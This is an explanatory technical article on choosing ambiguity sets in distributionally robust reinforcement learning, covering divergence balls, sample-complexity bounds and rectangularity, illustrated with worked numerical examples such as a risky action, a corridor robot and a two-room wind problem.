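# Choosing the ambiguity set in distributionally robust reinforcement learning

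## Robust decision-making and the set of models it guards against

Distributionally robust reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that studies how to act well in an environment whose behaviour is only partly known. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim of ordinary reinforcement learning as learning, from noisy samples, a decision rule that earns close to the highest long-term reward. One large family of methods estimates a model of the environment and then plans as if the estimate were accurate. The robust approach instead considers a set of candidate models, called the ambiguity set, and seeks the decision rule that does best under the worst of them. If the chosen set is too small, it may leave out the real environment, but if it is too large, the decision rule gives up return to guard against environments that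 do not exist, which researchers call conservatism.

### Markov decision processes

The usual mathematical framework is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a, s′) for moving from state s to state s′ under action a, and a transition kernel P. The kernel is a table of the probabilities P(s, a, s′) of each next state s′ for every state s and action a. In a stock-control problem, the state might be the number of items on the shelf and the action the size of today's order, and the kernel would describe how customer demand turns today's stock into tomorrow's. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

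A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much the future counts: a reward t steps ahead gets the weight γᵗ. The expected sum of all these weighted rewards is the return J(π, P), which depends on both the policy and the kernel. The value function V(s) gives the return from each possible starting state s. For a known kernel, the best achievable value function solves the Bellman equation, in which the sum runs over all next states s′:

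V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The value V of a state is therefore the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, under the action that maximises this sum. A planner can solve the equation by starting from any guess for V, computing the right-hand side, and using the result as the next guess. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Taking the maximising action in every state then gives an optimal policy, which needs neither memory nor randomness.

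In most applications, the transition kernel is an estimate. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robust control of Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices* (2005), warned that optimal policies can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities and that estimates of these probabilities are often far from accurate. For example, suppose a machine earns 1 per period until it breaks down permanently, and the discount factor is γ = 0.99. Its discounted value is 100 if it never breaks down, but only about 50 if it breaks down with probability 0.01 per period. An engineer who has watched 100 periods without a breakdown will estimate the probability as zero, yet a machine with the 0.01 breakdown rate will run for 100 periods without a breakdown about 37% of the time.

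A planner who picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. Ou and Bi (2024) describe this "optimizer's curse" in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, a review of the field. Suppose two actions are both truly worth 5, and each estimate is independently 4 or 6 with equal chance. The higher estimate averages 5.5, so the planner expects 5.5 on average but gets 5. Ou and Bi add that in a sequential problem, the skewed belief persists through the whole planning period.

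### The worst model in a set

A robust MDP keeps the states, actions and rewards and replaces the kernel P with an ambiguity set U of kernels. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes the problem as a max-min:

max over π of [min over P in U of J(π, P)]

The inner minimum is the robust value of the policy π, its return under the worst kernel in the set U. A common way to picture this is a game in which the decision-maker commits to a policy and an adversary, having seen it, picks the kernel in U that minimizes its return. The adversary is only a way to describe the minimum, and the environment does not have to be hostile.

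This formulation is appealing because it guarantees that, if the true kernel lies in U, the policy's true return is at least its robust value. When the set comes from random data, Grand-Clément notes, the guarantee holds with at least the probability that the set contains the true kernel. The probability can be higher because the policy's return may still reach its robust value when the true kernel is outside the set.

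The Bellman equation has a robust counterpart. Write U(s, a) for the set of next-state distributions that U allows after action a in state s. Then

V(s) = max over a of [min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]]

The only new part is the minimum, a small optimisation problem that the planner solves for every state and action on every pass. Repeated substitution still converges at the rate γ. This form of the equation assumes rectangularity, meaning that the adversary can choose the worst distribution separately for each state and action. For general ambiguity sets, even computing the robust value of one fixed policy can be intractable.

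### Ten observations and a radius

An example with one state and one action illustrates the minimum. Suppose that a planner has tried a risky action ten times, reaching a bad state three times, a middling state twice and a good state five times. These states are worth 0, 5 and 10, including both the immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows. The observed frequencies give the nominal probabilities (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), so the nominal value of the action is 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.

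An L1 ambiguity set contains every distribution whose L1 distance from the nominal one is at most the radius r. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding probabilities. Moving probability m from one state to another changes two entries by m each, which uses 2m of the radius, so the adversary can move at most r/2. The most damaging move shifts probability from the good state to the bad one, which lowers the planner's value by 10 per unit moved. Moving probability from the good state to the middling one, or from the middling state to the bad one, uses as much of the radius but does half the damage. The worst-case value is therefore 6 − 10 × r/2, or 6 − 5r.

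Suppose there is also a safe action whose value the planner knows to be exactly 4.5.

| Radius r | Worst distribution | Worst-case value of the risky action | Preferred action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) | 6 | risky |
| 0.2 | (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | 5 | risky |
| 0.3 | (0.45, 0.2, 0.35) | 4.5 | tie |
| 0.4 | (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | 4 | safe |
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | 1 | safe |

At r = 1, the adversary has taken all the probability from the good state. For larger r, it can only take probability from the middling state, and the value is zero from r = 1.4 onwards.

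Every row of the table uses the same ten observations. Only the radius changes the decision, which switches at r = 0.3. Whether switching is wise depends on the true probabilities, which the table does not contain. If the nominal estimate is exactly right, a planner who uses r = 0.4 gets 4.5 instead of 6, a loss of 1.5. If the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), the same planner gains 0.5 over one who trusted the estimate. If they are (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), they lie outside the set of radius 0.2, but the risky action is then worth 8, well above the minimum of 5 guaranteed within that set.

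Over many steps, the pessimism accumulates because the value of each next state is itself a worst-case value. If the minimum lowered the value by 1 at every state, as it does here with r = 0.2, the total reduction would be 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9.

### Where the formulation came from

The max-min idea is several decades older than its use in reinforcement learning. Satia and Lave's 1973 paper, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, treated finite MDPs with unknown transition probabilities using both a Bayesian formulation and a game formulation. For the game, the paper gave algorithms for the worst case and the best case over the possible kernels.

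This early work did not explain where the set comes from. Satia and Lave, and several authors after them, confined the kernel to a polytope, a region bounded by linear constraints. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, complained that they "do not discuss how one constructs this polytope". Ou and Bi make the related criticism that polytopes can describe statistical error badly and lead to excessively conservative policies.

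Iyengar's report, later published as Iyengar (2005), and the work of Nilim and El Ghaoui gave the field its modern form. Both built the set from statistical confidence regions, so that historical data and a chosen confidence level determine it. They also showed that planning with such sets takes only modestly more computation than ordinary planning. Iyengar credited Nilim and El Ghaoui with obtaining these computational results first, but argued that they had written down a robust Bellman equation without proving that its solution is the robust value. His own proof relies on rectangularity, which he took from work in economics on decision-makers with several prior beliefs. Following decision analysts, he used "uncertainty" for random outcomes with known probabilities and "ambiguity" for cases where the probabilities are unknown.

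### Two meanings of "distributionally robust"

Xu and Mannor's *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2012) introduced the phrase "distributionally robust" to the MDP literature. In their framework, the kernel is random, and the planner knows only that its distribution belongs to some family. The policy has to do well under the worst distribution in that family. The ambiguity set is therefore a set of distributions over kernels, whereas today the phrase usually refers to robustness over a set of kernels.

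The extra level lets the planner include statistical information. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (Chen, Yu and Haskell, 2018), for example, allows sets that combine what the planner knows about averages and spread with a limit on the distance from a reference distribution. A plain set of kernels only specifies which kernels are possible. Ou and Bi describe the older framework as a response to the conservatism of such sets.

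In the newer usage, an ambiguity set is a set of kernels. *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li and Shapiro, 2023) uses the term this way. The name still makes some sense, because each row of a kernel is a probability distribution over next states. However, Grand-Clément reserves "ambiguity set" for the older meaning and calls a set of kernels an "uncertainty set", while many reinforcement learning papers use both terms for a set of kernels.

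The two formulations are closely related. Suppose that nature draws a fresh kernel at every step, and that in the running example the draw is equally likely to give (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) or (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The chance of reaching the good state is then 0.5, the same as under the average distribution (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), so the planner can ignore the draw and use the average. Grand-Clément proves more generally that only the average kernels matter if nature draws the kernel independently at each step, the policy does not see the draw, and the family of distributions treats the states separately. If the set of average kernels is also closed and convex, the older problem reduces to a robust MDP over that set.

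The reduction depends on the fresh draws. If nature draws one kernel at the start and keeps it, the chance of reaching the good state on both of two tries is the average of 0.4² and 0.6², which is 0.26, whereas the average kernel gives 0.25. Early transitions also provide information about which kernel was drawn, so a good policy may need to depend on them. Grand-Clément notes that this fixed-kernel version is intractable in general, even with only two possible kernels whose probabilities the planner knows.

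### Four choices and two kinds of error

An ambiguity set of the kind in the running example involves four choices. The first is the centre, usually the nominal model, which may come from data or a simulator. Small changes in the centre can affect the planner's decision. If an eleventh trial of the risky action led to the bad state, the nominal value would fall from 6 to about 5.45, and the planner would switch to the safe action at a radius of 0.19 instead of 0.3.

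The distance measure determines the set's shape. The L1 distance measures how much probability moves but not where it goes, so shifting probability from a good outcome to a bad one uses no more of the radius than shifting the same amount to a middling one. The planner also chooses how errors are coupled across states and actions. If bad weather could spoil both the risky action and the supposedly safe one, the planner must decide whether the adversary can choose the worst case for each action separately or has to divide a limited total amount of error between them. Finally, the planner chooses the set's size, which for a ball is the radius.

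How far data can settle these choices depends on why the nominal model might be wrong. One reason is sampling error, the gap between the estimated and the true kernel that comes from having finite data. Ten observations put the probability of the good state at 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.16, which would fall to about 0.016 with a thousand observations in the same proportions. Sampling error shrinks at a well-understood rate, and Iyengar had this error in mind when he wrote about transition probabilities estimated from historical records.

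Deployment shift is a difference between the environment that produced the data or the simulator and the one in which the policy will operate. For example, customers may change their habits, or a robot may move from a simulator to a floor with different friction. Ou and Bi mention volatile environments alongside faulty estimates as causes of poor performance. The max-min problem handles both in the same way, since each is a distance between the centre of the set and the kernel under which the policy will operate. In the worst case, the two distances add up.

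However, more data affects them very differently. Suppose that the old environment has the probabilities (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) and the new one has (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), an L1 distance of 0.4. A million more transitions from the old environment would allow a planner to estimate its probabilities almost perfectly but would provide no information about the change. A planner whose radius shrank as the data grew would then have a radius close to zero, so it would choose the risky action, worth 4 in the new environment, over the safe one, worth 4.5.

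## The distance that gives the set its shape

The running example used the L1 distance, but researchers also use several other measures, each of which gives the ambiguity set a different shape. *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil, 2023) analyses four: total variation (half the L1 distance), the chi-square divergence, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and the Wasserstein distance. Chi-square and KL are not strictly distances, because swapping the two distributions can change the result.

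### Four balls and their worst cases

Let p̂ be the nominal distribution over next states after some action, p any other distribution, and v(s′) the value of next state s′, including the immediate reward. The planner needs the lowest average of v under any p in the ball of radius r around p̂. Searching over all the probabilities directly is slow when there are many states, but each of the four problems has a dual form, an equivalent problem in which the planner maximises over a single number.

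**Total variation** is ½ Σ |p(s′) − p̂(s′)|, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The adversary takes probability r from the most valuable states and puts it on the worst one. Chen and colleagues give the dual form

worst case = max over α of { E[min(v, α)] − r(α − min v) }

where E is the average under p̂ and min v is the lowest value of any state. The number α acts as a ceiling on the values. At r = 0.1, which is the L1 radius of 0.2 from the earlier table, the best ceiling is 10 and the formula gives 6 − 0.1 × 10 = 5. Once r exceeds 0.5, the adversary has emptied the good state, and the best ceiling drops to 5, the value of the middling one.

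**The chi-square divergence** is Σ (p(s′) − p̂(s′))²/p̂(s′). Dividing by p̂ makes it expensive to change a small probability by a given amount. The dual form is

worst case = max over α of { E[min(v, α)] − √(r Var[min(v, α)]) }

where Var is the variance under p̂. For small radii the ceiling has no effect, and the worst case is the mean minus √(r × variance). The variance in the running example is 0.2 × 25 + 0.5 × 100 − 36 = 19, so r = 0.05 gives 6 − √0.95, or about 5.03. The adversary changes each probability in proportion to its nominal size and to the gap between that state's value and the mean. Here the result is roughly (0.392, 0.210, 0.397). The middling state gains a little, because its value of 5 is below the mean of 6.

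**The KL divergence** is Σ p(s′) log(p(s′)/p̂(s′)), with the natural logarithm. Its dual form is

worst case = max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ log E[exp(−v/λ)] − λr }

The adversary multiplies each nominal probability by exp(−v/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one. This shifts probability smoothly from high-value states to low-value ones. In small balls, KL is close to half the chi-square divergence, so a KL radius of 0.025 should lower the value about as much as a chi-square radius of 0.05. It does, with a worst-case distribution of about (0.396, 0.205, 0.399) and a value of 5.01.

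**The Wasserstein distance** treats probability as a substance that costs something to transport. Someone first has to specify a ground metric d(s′, s″), the cost of moving one unit of probability from s′ to s″. The distance between p̂ and p is then the cost of the cheapest plan that turns one into the other. (Some versions use a power of d.) The dual form is

worst case = max over λ ≥ 0 of { E[min over s″ of (v(s″) + λd(s′, s″))] − λr }

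Here λ is the adversary's penalty per unit of transport. Given that penalty, the adversary decides for each nominal next state s′ whether to leave its probability alone or move it to some worse state s″. Suppose the three states lie on a line, with neighbours one unit apart. Moving probability from good to bad covers a distance of 2 and does 10 units of damage, while a single step covers a distance of 1 and does 5. Either way, the adversary does 5 units of damage per unit of distance, and the worst-case value at r = 0.1 is 5.5. If every pair of states were one unit apart, the Wasserstein distance would equal total variation and the worst-case value would be 5.

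### The same number in different units

A radius of 0.1 therefore defines a different set under each distance. The safe action in the running example has a value of 4.5, so the planner switches to it when the risky action's worst-case value falls below 4.5.

| Distance | Worst case at radius 0.1 | Radius at which the planner switches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation | 5.00 | 0.15 |
| Chi-square | 4.62 | 0.118 |
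| KL | 4.02 | 0.058 |
| Wasserstein, neighbours one unit apart | 5.50 | 0.30 |

At radius 0.1, a planner with a KL ball plays safe and the other three take the risk.

The conversion between radii depends on the action. In the running example, total variation 0.1 and chi-square 0.05 give nearly the same answer. But for an action that yields 10 with nominal probability 0.99 and 0 with probability 0.01, total variation 0.1 lowers the value from 9.9 to 8.9, while chi-square 0.05 lowers it by only about 0.22. This is because chi-square penalizes adding probability to a rare outcome more heavily than to a common one, whereas total variation penalizes both equally. Switching from one ball to the other therefore changes which actions look dangerous, even if the radii are matched on some typical action.

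Xu and colleagues ran into the problem of units in an experiment where a gambler bets on coin flips until the balance reaches 0 or 50. If heads is more likely than tails, the best ordinary policy is to bet one dollar at a time. With a nominal heads probability of 0.6 and a radius of 0.2, all four balls contained coins that favour the house, and all four robust policies adopted the betting strategy suited to such coins. With a nominal probability of 0.7 and the same radius, the policies differed because only some of the balls still contained an unfavourable coin. If the adversary can change only the coin, a radius of 0.2 around 0.7 reaches down to 0.5 under total variation, about 0.495 under chi-square and about 0.39 under KL. Xu and colleagues conclude that a robust policy is robust if its set includes "meaningful adversarial models", which makes whoever designs the set responsible for including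 them.

### Outcomes that never appeared in the data

The distances differ most on next states with a nominal probability of zero. If we add a fourth state to the running example, a disaster worth −100 that did not occur in the ten trials, the nominal value of the risky action is still 6.

KL and chi-square balls exclude the disaster at every radius. Both formulas divide by p̂, which is zero for the disaster, so giving the disaster any positive probability makes the divergence infinite. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* that once the KL radius reaches log(1/q), where q is the smallest positive nominal probability, the adversary puts all the probability on the worst next state that the nominal model allows. In the example q is 0.2, so a radius of 1.61 is sufficient. The worst case is then 0, and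 a larger radius does not lower it, although the disaster is worth −100.

An unrestricted total-variation ball of radius 0.1 lets the adversary move 0.1 of probability from the good state to the disaster. This loses 110 per unit of probability moved, so the value falls from 6 to −5. The term min v in the dual form ranges over the whole state space, so a single terrible state lowers the worst case of every action, including actions that could not physically lead there. In the stock-control problem, for instance, the adversary could empty a full warehouse overnight. A planner can avoid this by restricting the ball to next states known to be possible, but must then list those states.

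Under the Wasserstein distance, the worst case depends on the ground metric. If the disaster lies one unit beyond the bad state on the line, the adversary can use its budget of 0.1 to move 0.1 of probability from bad to disaster, which lowers the value by 10, to −4. If the disaster instead lies 20 units beyond the bad state, in proportion to its value, no move lowers the value by more than 5 per unit of Wasserstein distance, and the worst case is 5.5, the same as without the disaster. The ten observations do not favour either placement. A robot's position or a stock level has a natural metric, but many state spaces are just lists of labels with no natural distance between them.

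The right treatment depends on why the outcome is missing. If the disaster is impossible, KL and chi-square balls correctly exclude it. If it has a probability of 5%, then ten trials will miss it about 60% of the time, and the risky action's true value is 0.95 × 6 − 5 = 0.7, well below the safe action's 4.5. A planner using a KL or chi-square ball around the observed frequencies would not account for this risk, whatever the ball's radius.

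Only some φ-divergences impose this restriction to the same support, meaning the same set of possible outcomes, although Ou and Bi describe it as a limitation of the whole family. These divergences have the form Σ p̂(s′) φ(p(s′)/p̂(s′)) for some convex function φ. Under the convention Ou and Bi adopt, giving probability m to an unseen outcome adds m times the limit of φ(t)/t as t grows. The limit is infinite for KL and for the version of chi-square used here, but it is only ½ for total variation and 1 for KL with the two distributions swapped, which statisticians call the Burg entropy. Under the Burg entropy, a radius of 0.1 lets the adversary put about 9.5% on the disaster by shrinking all the other probabilities in proportion. The order of the two arguments in KL therefore determines whether the planner considers new outcomes at all.

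Another remedy is to move the centre of the set. If the planner gives the disaster a nominal probability of 0.01 and scales down the other probabilities, the nominal value is 4.94 and the variance rises from 19 to about 130. The worst-case value over the chi-square ball of radius 0.05 is then about 2.39 instead of 5.03. The 0.01 is a judgement rather than an observation, and under chi-square or KL it strongly affects the result.

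### Sets defined without a distance

Some sets are not defined by a distance from a nominal distribution. The oldest kind puts a lower and an upper limit on each transition probability. A simpler version, which Ou and Bi attribute to Osogami (2012), caps each probability at its nominal value divided by a single number α between 0 and 1, so an outcome with a nominal probability of zero stays at zero. In the running example, α = 0.8 lets the probability of the bad state rise to 0.375 and that of the middling state to 0.25, which leaves 0.375 for the good state and gives a worst case of 5. Osogami showed that planning against this set is equivalent to a form of risk-averse planning.

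Parametric sets go further and assume that the transitions follow a known family of distributions with unknown parameters. In the stock-control problem, the planner might assume a standard formula for customer demand and let the adversary choose only its average, within a confidence region. This rules out strange distributions that a ball would include, and the formula also gives sensible probabilities to levels of demand that nobody has seen yet. However, the guarantee fails if the family is wrong. The computation can also be awkward because the probabilities are usually not linear in the parameters, so Black and colleagues (2022), whose work Ou and Bi review, replaced the confidence region with a finite grid of parameter values.

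Moment-based sets restrict only summary statistics, for example by setting a range for the mean and a limit on the variance. They suit problems in which an outside quantity, such as demand, drives the transitions. Ou and Bi advise caution in other problems because it is hard to say what the mean and variance of a transition probability represent in practice. Moments also constrain the tails of the distribution only loosely. If the planner knows only that demand has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, the adversary can give a demand of 22 or more a probability of 1/17, or about 6%, compared with about 0.003% under a normal distribution.

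### How much data each distance needs

A planner who has chosen a distance and a radius still has to estimate the nominal model at the centre of the ball. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) analyses how many samples this takes. It assumes a simulator that samples next states from the nominal model for any state and action. The learner draws the same number of samples for each state-action pair, estimates the transition kernel from the observed frequencies, and solves the robust Bellman equation with the ball centred on that estimate. The goal is a policy whose robust value is within ε of the best possible from every starting state.

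In the table, S is the number of states, A the number of actions, γ the discount factor and q the smallest positive nominal probability. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the rates leave out constants and logarithms.

| Ambiguity set | Total number of samples |
| --- | --- |
| None (ordinary reinforcement learning) | N₀ = SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| Total variation, r < 1 | SA/((1 − γ)² max{1 − γ, r} ε²) |
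| Chi-square | at least N₀ × (1 + r/(1 − γ)), at most N₀ × (1 + max{√r, r}/(1 − γ)) |
| KL, r ≤ 1 | at most N₀ × (min{exp(2r/q), 1 + 2√r/q, 2/q} + √r/(1 − γ)) |

For total variation, Shi and colleagues proved matching upper and lower bounds on the amount of data needed, over almost the full range of radii, when ε is small enough. The robust problem never needs more data than the ordinary one, and it needs less when r exceeds 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99 and r = 0.1, it needs about a tenth as much.

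Learning with a chi-square set can take more data than ordinary learning. The 2023 upper bound was SA(1 + r)/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), which does not shrink to the ordinary rate as the radius goes to zero, even though the problem becomes the ordinary one. Chen and colleagues present the later refinement shown in the table. Its upper and lower bounds match when r is below about (1 − γ)² or above about 1, and in between they differ by a factor of at most √(1/(1 − γ)). With γ = 0.99 and r = 0.05, chi-square needs between 6 and 23 times as much data as ordinary learning, ignoring constants. In the running example, this chi-square ball gave nearly the same worst case as the total-variation ball of radius 0.1 (5.03 and 5).

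Part of the explanation is how each ball responds to errors in its centre. Under total variation, a small error in the estimated probabilities causes a roughly proportional error in the worst case. Under chi-square, the square root in the formula can magnify a small error. Suppose an action yields 10 except for a rare outcome worth 0, whose true probability is 0.0004 but which the learner estimates at 0.0001. The error in the mean is 0.003. At a chi-square radius of 1, the learner subtracts about 0.1 from the mean when it should subtract about 0.2, an error more than thirty times as large.

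Rare transitions matter for KL as well. Early bounds for KL grew exponentially with the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), which suggested that robust learning might be hopeless over long horizons. Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the exponential with a polynomial that involves 1/q². The bound in the table, by Wang and colleagues, is the sharpest so far and reduces to the ordinary rate when r is below both (1 − γ)² and q. With γ = 0.99 and r = 0.025, it is about 17 times the ordinary rate if q is 0.2 and about 330 times if q is 0.001. These are upper bounds, so the real requirement may be smaller, but Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows with 1/q for radii between 1 − γ and log(1/q). For radii above log(1/q), the requirement drops to about SA/q, whatever the accuracy ε, because the adversary always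 picks the worst possible next state and the learner only needs to find out which next states are possible, not how likely they are.

Less is known about Wasserstein balls. Xu and colleagues gave the first sample bound for them, but it is unlikely to be tight, because it tends to infinity as the radius shrinks to zero, where the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning and requires only a finite number of samples. Other extensions also cover only some of the distances. *ORVIT* (2025) treats chi-square and KL for a learner that has no simulator and must gather data by acting, and its chi-square bound again grows linearly with the radius. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) settles the rate for total variation when the goal is the long-run average reward, but leaves the other divergences open.

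### Why ease is not evidence

These results give a planner with little data a practical reason to prefer total variation. Computation also matters, because the planner has to solve the inner problem so often. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that people choose sets for such practical reasons. They write that the set is usually "hand-picked", and they justify studying total variation and chi-square by saying that both are easy to implement and already in use.

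A sample bound describes how quickly a learner can find the best policy for a given set, not whether that set resembles the real uncertainty, and a different set has a different best policy. Total variation needs fewer samples partly because the adversary can send probability r to the worst state from any state, after any action, which is the property that looked so extreme in the disaster example. The values of the best and worst states therefore cannot differ by more than 1/(1 − γ(1 − r)), which is about 9 for γ = 0.99 and r = 0.1, compared with 100 in the ordinary problem. Values that vary less are easier to estimate. But this reduction depends on assuming that a jump to the worst state is always possible, which is false in many environments. Very large KL balls need few samples for a similar reason, because the plan no longer depends on the probabilities at all.

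Yang and colleagues mention a hospital that learns a treatment policy from another hospital's records. Its patients might have the same complications at different rates, which would suggest a KL or chi-square ball. They might be somewhat sicker on a severity scale, which would suggest a Wasserstein ball with that scale as its metric. Or they might suffer a complication missing from those records, and every distribution in a KL or chi-square ball around the recorded frequencies would give it zero probability. Doctors may know which of these is plausible, but the sample bounds are the same in all three cases.

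For sampling error, the data help determine the shape. The standard error of an observed frequency p̂ after n trials is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), and a chi-square ball of radius r lets any single probability change by at most √(r p̂(1 − p̂)), as long as the result stays between 0 and 1. The two expressions have the same form, so a chi-square ball with r proportional to 1/n is wide where the estimates are noisy and narrow where they are precise. By contrast, a total-variation ball allows a frequency of 0.01 to rise by as much as a frequency of 0.5. But both expressions are zero at p̂ = 0, even though ten trials without a disaster are quite compatible with a 5% risk of one.

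## How errors in different states and actions are tied together

A ball around one next-state distribution covers only the row of the transition kernel for one state and action. The kernel has a row for every state and action, so the planner also has to specify which errors in different rows can occur together.

### A corridor with ten states

Suppose a robot must cross a corridor of ten states. In each state it fails with a nominal probability of 0.05, and the planner thinks the true probability could be as high as 0.15. The nominal chance of getting through is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The worst case depends on how many states' failure probabilities the adversary can raise at once.

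| States that can be bad | Lowest chance of survival |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.20 |

Every row of the table except the first uses the same local radius, which lets each state's failure probability rise by 0.1. If the robot could instead take a detour that it survives with a known probability of 0.45, it should use the corridor when at most two states can be bad and the detour otherwise.

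The right limit depends on what causes the errors. If each state is bad independently with probability 0.1, more than two are bad only about 7% of the time, and all ten are bad about once in ten billion cases. Sampling errors are often independent in this way, because each state is estimated from separate observations. But suppose that a wet floor makes all ten states bad together, and that the floor is wet 10% of the time. The average number of bad states is the same, yet a planner who allows for only two is unprotected whenever the floor is wet. Deployment shift can easily have a common cause like this, and then the pessimistic figure of 0.20 is correct. Linking the errors does not help the planner here, because all ten already go in the same direction in the worst case.

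### What the adversary sees before choosing

The robust Bellman equation given earlier assumes an (s,a)-rectangular set, in which any combination of allowed rows is an allowed kernel. In an s-rectangular set, each state s has a set U(s) of allowed combinations of rows, one row per action, and the adversary can choose any member of U(s) regardless of its choices in other states. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is therefore also s-rectangular. A non-rectangular set links different states. In the corridor with at most two bad states, for example, once two states are bad, the other eight must be good. A set derived from large-deviation theory and sets that vary a simulator's shared parameters are also generally non-rectangular.

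Ou and Bi, following Le Tallec (2007), explain the difference between (s,a)-rectangular and s-rectangular sets by what the adversary knows. With an (s,a)-rectangular set, the adversary sees the planner's action before choosing the distribution of the next state. With an s-rectangular set, the adversary knows the policy, including the probability it gives each action, but must choose a next-state distribution for every action before the planner's action is drawn.

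Sharing one budget between actions gives the planner a reason to randomise. Suppose the planner in the running example has two copies of the risky action, A and B, as well as the safe action worth 4.5. If the adversary has an L1 radius of 0.4 for each copy, both fall from 6 to 4 and the planner chooses the safe action. Now suppose the adversary has a total radius of 0.4 to divide between A and B. Always picking A still yields only 4, because the adversary uses the whole budget on A. But tossing a fair coin between A and B yields 5 however the adversary divides the budget, because each action is chosen only half the time. The planner should now prefer the coin toss to the safe action, although the worst case for each risky action is still 4.

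Randomising does not help against an adversary that reacts to the action drawn, so (s,a)-rectangular problems always have a deterministic optimal policy. This is one practical argument for using them because, as Grand-Clément points out, a randomised policy can be hard to explain to practitioners, for instance when the actions are medical treatments.

### Why dynamic programming works

Under s-rectangularity, the adversary can choose its rows in each state independently of its choices in other states, just as a policy can choose its actions. For a fixed policy, Grand-Clément therefore treats the adversary's problem as an ordinary MDP, in which the adversary's "action" in state s is a member of U(s) and its reward is the negative of the planner's. The worst choice in each state depends only on the values of the next states, and combining these choices always gives a kernel in the set.

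If the set is also closed and convex, the planner has a policy that depends only on the current state and is optimal from every starting state. Convexity matters because without it the planner may be able to learn which kernel is the true one. In an example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, and the adversary fixes which is which at the start. A memoryless policy can do no better than choose at random every time, whereas a policy with memory can choose at random once, observe the resulting state, and choose correctly from then on. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for each visit to the good state, the memoryless policy guarantees an expected return of about 2.37 and the policy with memory about 4.29. If the set also contains the averages of the two kernels, the adversary can pick the one that makes the two actions identical, and memory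 no longer helps. For (s,a)-rectangular sets, a memoryless policy is optimal even without convexity.

The robust Bellman equation can underestimate the worst-case expected return when the ambiguity set links different states. Suppose a robot starts in one of two rooms with equal probability, and success is worth 10. A wind that helps in one room hinders in the other, so the probability of success is p in the first room and 1 − p in the second, for the same unknown p between 0 and 1. The expected return is 5 for every value of p. The robust Bellman equation minimises over p separately in each room, so it sets p to 0 in the first room and 1 in the second and gives a value of 0, which is lower than the expected return under any kernel in the set. In effect, the equation replaces the set with the smallest s-rectangular set that contains it.

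### How hard the general problem is

Without rectangularity, computing the robust value of a fixed policy is NP-hard, which means that a method that solved every such problem quickly would also quickly solve a large family of problems with no known fast general method. Ou and Bi credit the hardness results to Bagnell and colleagues (2001) and Wiesemann and colleagues (2013), and note that the founding papers of 2005 called rectangularity essential without proving it.

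Grand-Clément gives a short proof that uses the classic puzzle of whether a network has a round trip that visits each of its n points exactly once. Each point becomes a state with a single action, and the reward is 1 whenever the process is at the starting point. The ambiguity set contains every kernel that moves only along the network's links and whose probabilities of entering each state, summed over all the states it could come from, add up to 1. This last condition couples the states, and it implies that the process returns to the start after at most n steps on average. The adversary tries to delay each return for as long as possible. The total discounted reward is at least 1/(1 − γⁿ), its value when the process comes back exactly every n steps, and the adversary can achieve this minimum only if the round trip exists. Computing the robust value would therefore solve the puzzle.

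This result concerns the hardest sets in a very broad class. The proof uses a convex polytope, so convexity alone does not make the problem easy. Many particular coupled sets are easy, though. For example, one line of arithmetic gives the worst case for the corridor with two bad states.

Grand-Clément proves that the Bellman equation gives the correct robust value for every reward function, starting distribution and discount factor only if the set's convex hull, meaning the set together with all averages of its members, is s-rectangular. A planner who needs the equation to work this generally can therefore hardly relax rectangularity at all. Similarly, if a closed convex set guarantees a policy that is optimal from every starting distribution, whatever the rewards and discount factor, then it must be s-rectangular. If the guaranteed policy must also be deterministic, the set must be (s,a)-rectangular.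 The proofs need only one-step problems, much like the example of the two rooms. But a coupled set can still work for particular rewards, so planners who know something about their rewards may be able to use one.

So far, the adversary has picked one kernel at the start and kept it. Grand-Clément also considers environments whose transition probabilities can change at every step, which gives another reason to use rectangular sets. If the adversary sees the current state and action before each choice, any closed set is equivalent to the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set that contains it. If it sees only the state, the set is equivalent to the smallest s-rectangular set that contains it. In the two-room example, an adversary that sees which room the robot is in can choose the wind for that room, so the value really is 0.

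If the adversary must choose before it learns the state, the coupling matters again and the robot gets 5. Planning becomes harder, because the adversary acts on a belief about which state the process is in, and the best policy may have to change over time. In one small example, a policy that changes after the first step guarantees 0.3125, compared with 0.3 for the best policy that never changes.

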